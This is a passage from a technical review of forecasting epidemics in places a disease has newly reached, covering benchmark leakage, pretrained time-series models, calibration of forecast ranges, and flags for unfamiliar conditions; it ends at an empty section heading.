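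The response to an outbreak also makes forecasts harder to judge, especially if a forecast helped prompt it. In 2014, early projections indicated that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa would keep growing rapidly without major measures. According to the summary of the DARPA challenge, these projections helped galvanise the international response. As with the French ranges, a low final count therefore can't show that the projections were wrong.

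This problem affects short forecasts less. In Bergerac, cases fell below the model's curve about two weeks after the spraying increased, because people who were already infected had yet to fall ill and see a doctor. A forecast for the next week or two is therefore mostly a test of the model. But it comes too late for many decisions, such as whether to hire and train spraying teams before the summer.

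## Experiments on places the model has never seen

Researchers can test far more forecasts on old records than on real invasions. They train a model on some places or diseases, use it to forecast others, and compare the forecasts with the recorded cases. One experiment can produce thousands of forecasts, none of which could have affected the outcome. But the places are new only to the model, since health workers had counted cases there for years, usually because the disease was common.

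### How the tests work and how they leak

In a leave-one-place-out test, researchers train a model on every place but one, forecast the missing place, and repeat this for each place. Sometimes they hold out several places at once. In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training on the place or the disease. In a short-history test, the model adjusts to a year or two of local counts, as if surveillance had only recently started.

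"Zero-shot" means that a model was not trained on data from the place it forecasts, but the model may still need local data as input. A pretrained time-series model forecasts by extending a series of past counts, and if the latest counts are all zeros, the most natural forecast is more zeros. A zero-shot test can therefore show how well a model follows an outbreak in an unfamiliar place, but it can show little about whether the model can forecast the first case.

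It is also hard to hide a place completely from a model. Flu, for example, usually peaks in neighbouring US regions within weeks of each other. If a model trains on nine regions up to 2024 and then forecasts the tenth for January 2018, its training data include how that winter went in neighbouring regions, which a forecaster working in January 2018 could not have known.

Rescaling can leak information too. Researchers often divide each place's counts by that place's average so that a model can learn from large and small places together. If the average includes weeks after the forecast date, it reveals the place's usual level. In the invented dengue example, the range for a new district was so much wider because that level was unknown.

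Other leaks come from the inputs. A test may use the weather that actually occurred, or case counts that health agencies corrected months later. Pretrained models may also have been trained on the same public records that researchers later use to test them. All these leaks tend to make forecasts look better than they would have been in real use.

### The case that pretraining generalises

The broadest support comes from *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 models on 40 public datasets covering eight diseases. The two pretrained models, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors at short, medium and long horizons. Their lead was clearest at the long horizons, which were 30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months depending on how often cases were reported. The other 13 models included random forests, LSTMs and a last-value baseline. Those that needed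 training learned from earlier records of the same places, an advantage the pretrained models did not have. However, the study ran the other models mostly on default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The ranking of methods varied by disease. The pretrained models did best on airborne diseases such as COVID-19, whose curves are fairly regular, while older machine-learning methods coped better with the sudden spikes of mosquito-borne diseases. The pretrained models were also less consistent on short records with many zeros, such as Mexico's Zika record (136 weeks, about 75% zeros) and Brazil's chikungunya record (72 months, 45% zeros). Such records look most like what a newly invaded region would have.

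Even where the data recorded an invasion, Panja and colleagues didn't test forecasts made at its start. They used a fixed forecast origin, and the models needed most of each record for training. Colombia's Zika record runs from August 2015 to June 2017, so the last 12 weeks fall well after the epidemic of 2015–16.

In *TREA-Net*, Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts made from short local histories. They gave the models only the first 78 or 104 weeks of weekly dengue counts from 22 Mexican states and 15 Malaysian ones. The models then forecast up to eight weeks ahead over the rest of each record. One of them, TiRex, is a pretrained time-series model that had no training on dengue. The table gives the average error in weekly cases.

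| Model | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSIR, a transmission model | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 75.7 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| Best neural network trained locally | 28.4 | 29.0 | 68.7 | 61.0 |
| TiRex, zero-shot | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with the TREA-Net correction | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

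With 78 weeks of local data, TiRex's error was 16% lower than the best locally trained network's in Malaysia and 20% lower in Mexico. With 104 weeks, the gap shrank to 8% in Malaysia and 1% in Mexico. Two countries are a small sample, but it makes sense that pretraining helps most when local data is scarce, and that six more months of local counts can replace much of its benefit.

The correction in the last row tries to add knowledge of dengue from countries with long records. It works in four steps:

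1. ETSIR projects the next eight weeks from recent cases, temperature and rainfall.
2. TiRex, or another forecasting network, makes its own forecast.
3. A small network compares the two forecasts and works out an adjustment. Shukla and colleagues trained it on 16 years of data from Colombia and 19 from Nicaragua.
4. The local data set just two numbers, which scale and shift the adjustment for the new country.

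On the rescaled counts that the model uses, the corrected forecast is

$$\hat y=\hat y^{B}+\gamma\,g\,\Delta+\beta$$

where $\hat y^{B}$ is the original forecast, $\Delta$ the proposed adjustment and $g$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to apply. The two local numbers are $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

The transfer from Colombia and Nicaragua helped only in Malaysia. When Shukla and colleagues trained the adjustment on 104 weeks of local data instead, the error rose by 5% in Malaysia and stayed about the same in Mexico. Removing ETSIR's projection raised the error more, by 7.5% in Malaysia and 11.5% in Mexico. The increase in Malaysia is a little surprising, given how badly ETSIR did there by itself.

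ETSIR can't forecast a disease's arrival, and neither can the growth curves that DARPA's entrants fitted to chikungunya. ETSIR multiplies the previous week's value by a growth factor, so after a week without cases it forecasts zero cases for every later week, regardless of the weather. Shukla and colleagues say that TREA-Net isn't designed for places with no history.

### The case that it adds little over simple baselines

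A forecaster in a newly affected place would probably use data from neighbouring places. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested whether that helps. The study ran 11 models that use information on which places border each other, along with three simpler methods, on 11 datasets of COVID-19, flu-like illness and other respiratory disease. It retrained the models every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations, about two years of weekly counts or just over three months of daily ones.

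Every method beat the last-value baseline less than half the time. Almost no method beat it during outbreaks either, and all but two did significantly worse, even though carrying the last value forward should fail when counts change fast. The models forecast too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many outside them, much like the models in the COVID-19 hub.

Lyu and colleagues then tried to improve the models by adding knowledge about epidemics, such as transmission equations or day-of-the-week effects. Some additions cut the error by more than 20% for a particular model and dataset, but more often an addition increased the error. Many models still did worse than the baseline even with the best combination chosen for each case. An AI agent then spent 24 hours improving a model and tried more than 250 ways of representing neighbours. Its model beat the baseline on six of the 11 datasets,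 but it kept much of that improvement after the researchers removed all the information about neighbours.

This is good evidence that borders don't predict well where the next outbreak will be. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because none of the models was a pretrained time-series model. The places also weren't held out, because each forecast used the place's own recent counts.

The two benchmarks also give different results for the last-value baseline, which had the worst typical errors in EpiCastBench. Different forecast horizons probably explain part of this. SpatialEpiBench forecasts at most four weeks ahead. On its flu data, every method did worse than the baseline one week ahead, and a few did slightly better four weeks ahead. EpiCastBench forecasts much further ahead, and a count from two years ago is a poor guide to today's. Its models could also learn from long records,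 up to 2,088 weeks in one case, while SpatialEpiBench allowed 100 observations. A town with a new virus is closer to SpatialEpiBench's conditions.

Only one of these studies held out whole regions. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 years of weekly flu-like illness data from the ten US health regions. In one test the models forecast later weeks in regions they had trained on, and in the other they forecast regions they had never seen. The table shows the mean squared error of the one-week-ahead forecasts.

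| Model | Trained on flu data | Familiar regions | Unseen regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Yes | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| TFT | Yes | 0.143 | 0.191 | 34% |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| iTransformer | Yes | 0.132 | 0.256 | 94% |
| Chronos-T5-base | No | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |
| Chronos-Bolt-base | No | 0.193 | 0.247 | 28% |

Every model did worse in the second test, on regions left out of training, but the test itself must have been harder. The two Chronos models had no training on any of the ten regions, so all ten were equally unfamiliar to them, yet their errors still rose by 28% and 44%. The errors of PatchTST and TFT, two neural networks built for time series, rose by about as much, so the unfamiliar regions probably added little to their errors. The errors of the LSTM and iTransformer seem to have risen more.

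PatchTST, trained from scratch on the other regions, performed best in the unseen ones and clearly beat all the Chronos models. This is evidence against the idea that general pretraining is enough. But Jafari and colleagues found that pretraining PatchTST on other data, such as flu hospital admissions, cut its average error over four weeks from 0.439 to 0.412 in familiar regions. They didn't test the pretrained versions in unseen regions, so the experiment doesn't settle whether pretraining helps a good model in a new place.

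Time-LLM adapts a language model, here GPT-2, to numerical series. Before any training on flu data, its error in unseen regions was 10.8, far worse than predicting the historical average. Training on flu data reduced the error to 0.357, still more than twice PatchTST's.

The influenza results are also only a mild test of how models handle unfamiliar places. The ten regions are in one country and share a flu season and a reporting system. The data were split by region, not by year, so a model may have trained on other regions' data from the winters it had to forecast. Like the main comparison in TREA-Net, the study's tables have no last-value baseline, which is a real gap given the SpatialEpiBench results.

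Differences in the competing networks' training data explain some of the apparent conflict in the evidence on pretraining. Pretrained models did well against networks trained on only 78 weeks of data, and poorly against a network trained on about nine similar regions with 20 years of data each. When a disease has only just arrived in a country, the first situation is more likely. These results don't show that a pretrained model would beat simply repeating the last observed value over the next week or two, and for mosquito-borne diseases EpiCastBench suggests that older methods may do as well or better.

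### From one disease to another

A new pathogen has no records anywhere, so forecasters must use data from other diseases. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *T-LLM* that larger training collections can help only to a limited extent here. Developers can always gather more text or images, but new epidemic data arrive only as epidemics happen.

In Guo and Zhang's method, T-LLM, a small "teacher" model learns the trends and cycles in a series, and a language model learns to reproduce the teacher's forecasts. The language model then forecasts without the teacher. Their tests include training on influenza and forecasting COVID-19, and they report that T-LLM did better than earlier forecasters based on language models, including in zero-shot tests. Time-LLM's results on flu suggest that those earlier forecasters are weak baselines. A fairer comparison for a new disease would be with a pretrained time-series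 model or a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* replaces past epidemics with simulated ones. The older method of analogues looks for periods in past outbreaks that resemble the current outbreak's recent weeks and uses what happened next as the forecast. This works badly for a new disease, which has no past outbreaks to search. The synthetic version searches a large library of simulated epidemic curves, which cover many ways an outbreak might rise and fall.

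On US COVID-19 data, this method had a better WIS than about three quarters of the hub's models, and its ranges had near-nominal coverage. This is probably the most encouraging result for a new pathogen, because the method doesn't need to search records of any real disease. It needs a run of local counts to match, so it can't predict whether an outbreak will start. The library was also built after the pandemic's main waves, when the shape of COVID-19 curves was already known. A forecaster in March 2020 might have simulated a narrower set of epidemic curves.

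### How the ranges held up

Most of this work did not measure calibration. Lyu and colleagues, Panja and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues, and Guo and Zhang all tested single-number forecasts, so their results cannot show whether a stated range is reliable in an unfamiliar place. Jafari and colleagues write that their best model's forecasts "stay calibrated" at longer horizons, but they measured only the size of the errors. Besides the work on synthetic analogues, three studies scored ranges.

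#### Dengue in Mexico and Malaysia

Shukla and colleagues put 90% ranges around the TREA-Net forecasts made with 104 weeks of local data. They used a conformal method, which sets the ranges from past errors, and added new errors during the test so the ranges could adapt. The ranges contained about 87% of outcomes in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped, the ranges would have had to be about 9% wider in Mexico and 25% wider in Malaysia to contain 90%.

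Their explanation is that the validation weeks mostly had few cases, while the test weeks included larger epidemics with larger errors. This is plausible because the validation period was only 20 weeks long and could easily miss a dengue season. A place where the disease has just arrived would be worse off, because it would have no errors from a high season at all.

Plain TiRex had about the same coverage as the corrected version, so the dengue knowledge from Colombia and Nicaragua didn't make the ranges more reliable. The correction made them 29.6% narrower eight weeks ahead in Mexico without reducing coverage, but plain TiRex's ranges were narrower one and two weeks ahead.

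These results are fairly good for a short-history test, and 81% is better than many of the hub's COVID-19 models achieved. But dengue had circulated in both countries for a long time, so the populations had already been exposed to it even though Shukla and colleagues shortened the data record. Their experiment imitates a place with a new surveillance system, which is easier to forecast for than a place with a new disease.

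#### Dengue in Colombia, with 16 years of data

Forecast ranges can be badly calibrated even where records are long. Pathak and Chakraborty compared eight models that produce 95% ranges, including three of their own. For dengue in Colombia, they had 835 weeks of counts from 33 departments and held back the final weeks as a test. They also forecast tuberculosis in 31 Chinese provinces from only 60 months of data. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside the 95% ranges.

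| Model | Kind | Colombia dengue, 4 weeks | Colombia dengue, 13 weeks | China tuberculosis, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GpGp | Statistical, Gaussian process | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Prob-iTransformer | Neural network | 93 | 97 | 39 |
| MVEN | Their own, no spatial links | 85 | 85 | 46 |
| STEN | Their own, spatial | 82 | 75 | 34 |
| GCEN | Their own, spatial | 77 | 74 | 44 |
| DeepAR | Neural network | 75 | 80 | 72 |
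| DiffSTG | Image-style generative model | 75 | 83 | 99 |
| STESN | Neural network | 38 | 37 | 9 |

The 38% for STESN is probably unfair to the method, because its developers recommend a calibration step that Pathak and Chakraborty left out to compare the raw ranges. Among the other models, coverage four weeks ahead still varied from 75% to 94% for the same disease in the same weeks and departments. The choice of model mattered a lot, and nobody could have told from the models' labels which one to choose.

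A model's coverage in one setting also did not reliably predict its coverage in another. Prob-iTransformer's coverage was 93% in Colombia and 39% in China, while DiffSTG's was 75% and 99%. The short Chinese record may explain some of the low figures, but not all of them. For Japanese tuberculosis, with 216 months of data, the ranges from Pathak and Chakraborty's own models contained only 41% to 63% of outcomes six months ahead.

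The figures for Colombia rest on less evidence than they seem to. They cover only 132 outcomes, from four weeks in 33 departments at the end of 2022, so one unusual month would affect most of them together. Pathak and Chakraborty report a standard deviation of one or two points for each figure, but it comes from drawing new forecasts from the same trained model 50 times, so it doesn't measure how coverage would change in another season.

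They call coverage a misleading measure, which is fair for GpGp and Prob-iTransformer, whose ranges were often too wide to use. But good overall scores can also mislead. In the Chinese data, GCEN had a better continuous ranked probability score than DeepAR (259 against 402) because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes. DeepAR had the better interval score for the 95% range, at about 6,770 against 7,600. The interval score would matter more to a hospital planning for the worst case.

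All these models were trained on data from the departments or provinces they forecast. With 16 years of local data, the true value still fell outside the 95% range at least 15% of the time for most of these models, instead of the expected 5%. The ranges seem unlikely to do better in a department with no data.

#### Descriptions of places in Mexico

*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) tests a Google model that compresses information on a place's weather, air quality, local facilities and web searches into 330 numbers, called an embedding. The model learns by reconstructing its inputs and needs no disease records, so it can produce an embedding for a town that has never had dengue.

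One study forecast monthly dengue cases in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. TimesFM made the initial forecast from past cases, climate and population. A second model learned from the previous 24 months how far each quantile tended to miss in places with particular embeddings, and shifted the quantiles to correct for this.

One month ahead, the embeddings improved the average WIS by 0.0051, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0027 to 0.0081. Forecasts got better in 48% of municipalities and slightly worse in the rest, so the average gain came from larger improvements in a minority of places. Three and six months ahead, the average WIS got slightly worse, though not significantly.

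Muslim and colleagues stress that the gains were largest where dengue was circulating. One month ahead, WIS improved by 0.017 to 0.027 in municipalities that had cases in the target month and by 0.0012 in those that had none. But they grouped the municipalities by the outcome, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Any method that raised all forecasts would look better where cases occurred and worse where they didn't. The three-month forecasts followed this pattern, improving in municipalities with medium and high counts and getting worse in those with none. The one-month result is more convincing because the embeddings helped a little in both groups.

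The forecasts may also have drawn on information from after the dates they were made. Muslim and colleagues used embeddings from October 2023 for forecasts from 2020 onwards, because Google hadn't kept older ones. The embeddings include web searches, and dengue was unusually common in Mexico in 2023–24, so they may carry some trace of where the disease had spread or was about to spread. A repeat with embeddings from October 2025 gave nearly the same result, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because that date is also later than every forecast in the test. Scoring only the forecasts made after October 2023 would be a cleaner check.

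The cholera study in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers trained the model on data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo up to October 2023 and tested it on the next 89 weeks. They forecast whether each of 403 health zones would go from a quiet week to at least 100 suspected cases within three weeks. Such surges occurred only about 1% to 2% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked. Of the five zones with the highest forecast risk each week, an average of 1.78 had a surge when the model forecast eight weeks ahead from case history alone, and 2.10 did when it also used embeddings. The embeddings made no significant difference one and two weeks ahead.

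These measures show how well the model ranked the zones, but a good ranking can come with probabilities that are far too high or too low. A better WIS doesn't show that the dengue ranges were calibrated either. Both models had trained on past data from the municipalities or health zones they were tested on, so neither test covered new places. In the cholera study, the gains were largest in the 15 zones where the disease was already endemic. In the 340 zones with only occasional cases, the gain four weeks ahead was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

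## Do models show that they are outside their experience?

Nobody can check a forecast's coverage in a town that has just reported its first case, so it would help to have a warning when conditions are unlike the training data, which machine-learning researchers call being out-of-distribution. The warning could be a wider forecast range, a separate flag, or no forecast at all. Researchers have tested some of these warnings, but mostly on unusual seasons in places with long records.

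### Ranges that widen by themselves

Many neural networks produce a mean and a variance for each future week, and forecasters build the range from these. In training, the variance settles at a level that fits the errors in known places. It needn't allow for the mean being wrong in a new one. If $\theta$ stands for everything the forecaster doesn't know about a place, the total variance of the outcome $y$ is

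$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}[\mu(\theta)]$$

where $\mu(\theta)$ and $\sigma^2(\theta)$ are the mean and variance that the forecaster would use if $\theta$ were known. The term with $\sigma^2$ is the randomness of the epidemic itself. The term with $\mu$ is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. In the invented dengue example, these were $0.8^2$ and $1.2^2$ on the log scale, so a network that left out epistemic uncertainty would miss about 69% of the variance in a new district.

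Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt*, made an early attempt to tie the missing part to unfamiliarity. Their model, EpiFNP, forecasts the share of US doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness. It works roughly like this:

1. A neural network turns the current season so far into a list of numbers, and does the same for every past season.
2. The model measures the distance $d$ between the current season's list and each past season's list, and calculates a similarity of $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant.
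3. It links the current season to each past season at random, with a probability equal to their similarity.
4. The linked seasons determine a hidden variable. If there are no links, the hidden variable is pure noise with a variance of 1.
5. A final network turns the hidden variable, a summary of all past seasons and the current season's own list into a forecast. Many repetitions give a distribution.

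Suppose $\gamma$ is 1. A past season at a distance of 0.5 gets a link 78% of the time, and one at a distance of 2 gets a link 2% of the time. If three past seasons are at 0.5, the chance of at least one link is 99%. If all ten past seasons are at 2, the chance of no links is 83%. Without links, the hidden variable is mostly noise, and the repeated forecasts should scatter more widely.

Models are not guaranteed to show that they are outside their experience. The final network also receives the current season's list directly, which Kamarthi and colleagues added so that the model could extrapolate beyond past seasons. The noise has the same variance however strange the season is, so the forecast range could widen by about the same amount for a season somewhat unlike the past as for one nothing like it.

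Kamarthi and colleagues tested EpiFNP on the six US flu seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20, using earlier seasons back to 2003–04 for training. They measured calibration as the average gap between stated and actual coverage across all levels from 0 to 100%, where 0 is perfect. EpiFNP scored 0.068 two weeks ahead, 0.081 three weeks ahead and 0.035 four weeks ahead. Empirical Bayes, an older statistical method, scored 0.070, 0.082 and 0.085, so EpiFNP was noticeably better calibrated only at four weeks. However, EpiFNP's typical errors were 36% to 60% smaller.

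The EpiFNP paper also covers two abnormal seasons, 2009–10, with the H1N1 flu pandemic, and 2019–20, when COVID-19 caused an unusual third peak in visits. In 2019–20, EpiFNP's error three weeks ahead was 18% lower than the next best model's, and its 95% range contained the third peak. The model was less likely to link to past seasons around peaks, and its ranges widened there, as designed. But every season has a peak, and counts near a peak are always hard to forecast, so the widening is only weak evidence that the ranges respond to unfamiliar conditions.

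A later test of the same season gave a much worse result for EpiFNP. *EPI-SST* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own model and two others on 33 three-week-ahead forecasts from October 2019 to May 2020. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column is a rough estimate of coverage based on the calibration error, assuming that errors are bell-shaped, forecasts are correctly centred and ranges are all too narrow by the same factor.

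| Model | Calibration error | Continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) | Equivalent coverage of a 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPI-SST | 0.058 | 0.778 | 90% |
| RNP | 0.134 | 1.208 | 80% |
| DSSM | 0.245 | 1.786 | 59% |
| EpiFNP | 0.254 | 0.884 | 58% |

All three comparison models gave ranges that were too narrow. EpiFNP's were the worst calibrated, but its forecasts were accurate enough to give it the second-best overall score. Kamarthi and colleagues had found RNP, another neural network, to be worse calibrated than EpiFNP, with calibration errors of 0.43 to 0.46 over their six seasons. In both papers, the team's own model came out best. This often happens when a team tunes its own model more carefully than its rivals', which is a reason not to trust either ranking very far.

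EPI-SST's calibration error in the run that Chen and colleagues feature was 0.037. Even a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.05 on 33 independent forecasts by chance, so that season's data can't distinguish EPI-SST from a perfectly calibrated model. They also can't show that it is perfectly calibrated, because forecasts for neighbouring weeks tend to have similar errors, so there are effectively fewer than 33 independent forecasts.

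The design of EPI-SST has little to do with detecting unfamiliarity. Its mean follows the renewal equation, in which new infections equal a reproduction number times a weighted sum of recent infections. A separate part of the network sets the variance. Training adds a penalty

$$\lambda(\ell-m)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, $m$ a preset level and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards it. Chen and colleagues chose $m$ and $\lambda$ on earlier data. The variance can still move with the input, but the penalty discourages it from moving far. When they removed the penalty in a test on COVID-19 hospital admissions, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.071. So part of the good calibration came from restraining the width, which is nearly the opposite of EpiFNP's idea.

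The preset level worked in 2019–20 but may not work elsewhere. For measles, EPI-SST's calibration errors were 0.13 to 0.14 at four to six weeks ahead, as large as RNP's in the unusual flu season. Chance can't explain errors that large across more than 36,000 test forecasts, but the measles data include many weeks with few or no cases, which distort any model's coverage.

In the unfamiliar 2019–20 season, both models were still forecasting for a familiar place, with a long series of past US seasons and the current season's counts. In a newly invaded town, EpiFNP would have to borrow past seasons from other places, and the current season would be all zeros until the first case. Because those zeros look like any summer elsewhere, the similarities would probably be high and the range narrow, when the forecaster needs a wide one.

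### Disagreement between models

Models built in different ways may diverge when conditions are new, and their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. How much of that disagreement the combined forecast reflects depends on how the forecaster combines the models.

*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates about 100,000 predictions of daily cases in Australia's eight states and territories from July 2020 to December 2022. The ensemble combined 2,000 simulated epidemic curves from each of up to four teams, weighting the teams equally. On 15 March 2022, one model's range for Victoria was extremely broad. The researchers judged it highly uncertain but consistent with the data and kept it, which made the ensemble's range extremely broad too.

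The ensemble kept the warning because it pooled the teams' curves. CDC's method, which takes the median of each quantile, would have removed almost all of it.

A few months earlier, when the Omicron BA.1 variant brought the sharpest change in the Australian data, the models' ranges were too narrow, so a wide range on one date doesn't show that they reliably widened their ranges when they should have. The forecasts first undershot the surge and then overshot it, and they put the peaks about two weeks too late. Models that share an outdated assumption can agree with one another and all be wrong. Moss and colleagues blame the errors partly on mechanistic models that didn't account for weaker vaccine protection, rapid changes in the share of infections that people reported, or school holidays.

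Disagreement between models still carries information, and Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) measured how much in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They used Covasim, a program that simulates individual people infecting one another, to create 324 outbreaks in a population of one million. The outbreaks combined different values of four disease features, such as the chance that a case becomes severe, with four patterns of how much people move around. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days later.

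For each date, the researchers measured how much the 14 forecasts disagreed by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. If the forecasts average 100 patients with a standard deviation of 20, the result is 0.2. The correlation between this ratio and the percentage error of the median ensemble a week later was 0.51. The researchers put the highest correlation they could expect at about 0.6, because a very uncertain forecast is sometimes right by luck, so even a perfect measure of uncertainty can't predict individual errors exactly. The error was small when the models agreed closely and varied widely when they disagreed.

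That is probably the best result for any automatic warning, but it comes from simulations with perfect data. The analysis also left out every date with fewer than ten people in hospital, which was 44% of the total. These dates include the start of each outbreak, the period that matters most for a new place. The measure breaks down there anyway. If all 14 models forecast zero, it becomes zero divided by zero, and the models agree only because they were all given the same empty record.

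### Flags for unfamiliar conditions

Mapmakers can add a mask that marks places where a model is extrapolating. One standard mask, the multivariate environmental similarity surface, compares a new place with the known places one variable at a time. If the new value is outside the known range, the score is negative and shows how far outside it is, as a percentage of the range's width. If the value is inside, the score is

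$$2\times\min(f,\,100-f)$$

where $f$ is the percentage of known places with a lower value. The score is 100 at the middle of the known values and close to 0 near the edges. A place's overall score is its lowest score on any variable.

The other standard mask, the area of applicability, considers all the variables together. The mapmaker puts them on a common scale, weights them by how much the model relies on them, and measures the distance between the new place's values and those of the most similar known place. Dividing this by the average distance between known places gives a dissimilarity index. The mask covers places whose index exceeds a cut-off, which is the largest index found when each known place is compared with the others, excluding outliers.

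In an invented example, a virus has spread in five towns with July temperatures of 22, 24, 25, 26 and 28°C and densities of 500, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,500 people per square kilometre, respectively. If temperature and density have equal weights, the cut-off for the dissimilarity index is 0.71.

| New town | July temperature | People per km² | Similarity score | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
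| Mild | 24.5°C | 1,800 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Cool | 19°C | 1,500 | −50 | 0.91 |
| Hot and thinly populated | 27.5°C | 750 | 40 | 0.89 |

Both masks mark the cool town as unfamiliar, but only the area of applicability marks the hot, thinly populated one. That town's temperature and density are each within the known range, yet all the hot towns on record are crowded, so the model has no data on that combination.

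Whether a model flags a place as outside its experience depends on which places count as known. A single misplaced record from a town at 17°C would give the cool town a positive similarity score. For the 2016 Zika map by Carlson, Dougherty and Getz, a mask based on the 60 records alone would be much stricter than one that counted the 1,000 random points as known, which would class nearly any climate as familiar.

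Neither mask can account for a variable that isn't in the model, such as immunity or doctors' experience with the disease. Newly invaded towns usually differ from known places in these ways, so a climate-based mask would probably give no warning in many of the towns that most need one.

A detector that monitors only case counts can miss a change that first appears in other data. On 11 June 2022 the Australian team reported forecasts of falling COVID-19 cases in every state and territory, in line with recent counts. Five days later it received genetic data from New South Wales that showed how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. The next forecasts included this advantage and predicted rises everywhere, although case counts still showed no upward trend. Cases began to rise later that month.

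#### When every alarm goes off

A flag shows that conditions have changed but not how much the change will harm the forecast. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on business records, not epidemics. The models classified orders in a company's supply chain, for example by payment terms or shipping conditions. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, set the size of their conformal prediction sets on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. A prediction set is like a range for categories, listing possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time.

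All eight tasks went through the same disruption from COVID-19, but coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points for one and by 77.1 for another, from 90.8% to 13.7%. Lee ran three standard detectors on the data: a statistical comparison of the old and new records, a classifier trained to tell them apart, and a stability index that banks use to monitor credit scores. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their correlation with the fall in coverage was at most 0.19.

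Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation well, and a value of 0.19 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The alarms were also easy to trigger. Lee counted the stability index as a signal above 0.002, when the usual threshold is 0.1, and with tens of thousands of records per task, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Some differences were also bound to appear, since new orders have new document numbers. Whatever the true correlation, the alarms went off for the task that lost almost nothing as well as for the one that lost nearly everything, so a user couldn't have told from them which model to stop using.

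In the tasks that failed worst, the prediction sets got smaller while coverage collapsed, when they should have grown. A model's stated confidence can therefore rise on unfamiliar data even as its predictions become less reliable.

Lee found that a model's reliance on its most important input was a better predictor of the fall in coverage. Across the eight tasks, that input's share of total importance had a correlation of 0.83 with the fall, and adding eight datasets from other fields gave 0.85. In the worst cases the input was a document number, which can't mean the same thing for new orders. The measure still raised a false alarm for the task whose coverage fell by 0.1 points, and it worked much less well for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted trees that Lee mainly used. The 40% cut-off that Lee suggests isn't suitable for epidemics. But it seems sound to worry more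 about an unfamiliar value of an input that strongly affects the forecast than of one that hardly does, and the area of applicability weights inputs accordingly.

### When a forecaster gives no forecast

In practice, people usually decide when to hold a forecast back. The Australian team published no ensemble forecast for a state if it knew of or strongly suspected a data problem it couldn't fix. It was in direct contact with the people who ran the state databases, so it heard about such problems quickly. It also reviewed each model every week and left out any that reacted too strongly to the latest, incomplete counts.

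Models could also be left out if their forecasts differed dramatically from what the team expected. This rule catches mistakes but could discard the one model that has detected something new. The reviewers kept the broad Victorian forecast because they asked whether it was consistent with the data and didn't require it to look like the others.

Forecast hubs let teams skip forecasts. FluSight teams need not submit every week, but those that submit too few forecasts are left out of the full evaluation, as LUcompUncertLab's human-judgement forecasts were. CDC also considers a flu forecast eligible for the ensemble even if it covers only one state. Readers can learn little from a missing forecast unless the team gives the reason. In Australia, the University of Adelaide's model was missing in some weeks because of computing problems, and later because the team was short of staff.

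CDC uses written caveats instead. On its February 2026 flu page, it warned that the ensemble "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends" and listed the places with incomplete hospital reporting. These notes give readers information that isn't in the models' ranges, but they don't widen the published ranges. The warning about rapid changes is general, so readers still have to judge whether such a change is under way. The list is more specific, but it covered over half of the states and territories that week.

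A hub could reward honest refusals by charging a fixed number of points for each missing forecast. A forecaster would then do best to submit whenever the expected score was better than the charge. The difficulty is that the forecaster has to work out the expected score from the model's own range. Suppose the charge is 20 points, and the hub uses the continuous ranked probability score. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ and real errors with standard deviation $\tau$ around the same centre, the average score is

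$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

A forecaster who trusts the model's $\sigma$ of 20 cases expects a score of 11.3, so submitting looks like the better choice. If the real errors in the new place have a standard deviation of 50, the average score is 31.7, which is worse than submitting nothing. A forecaster who knew the right figure of 50 would expect 28.2 and refuse to submit. An overconfident model therefore leads to too few refusals, which makes this rule least reliable in the new places where it is most needed.

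Software can also hide a model's failure. When one of their models failed to fit the data, Béchade and colleagues replaced its forecast with the average of the past seven days. This kept the comparison between models complete, but in live use a failure to fit might be a useful sign that something is wrong. In 2025, by contrast, the French chikungunya model produced no forecast for Bergerac, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a low risk.

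### How ranges recover once local outcomes arrive

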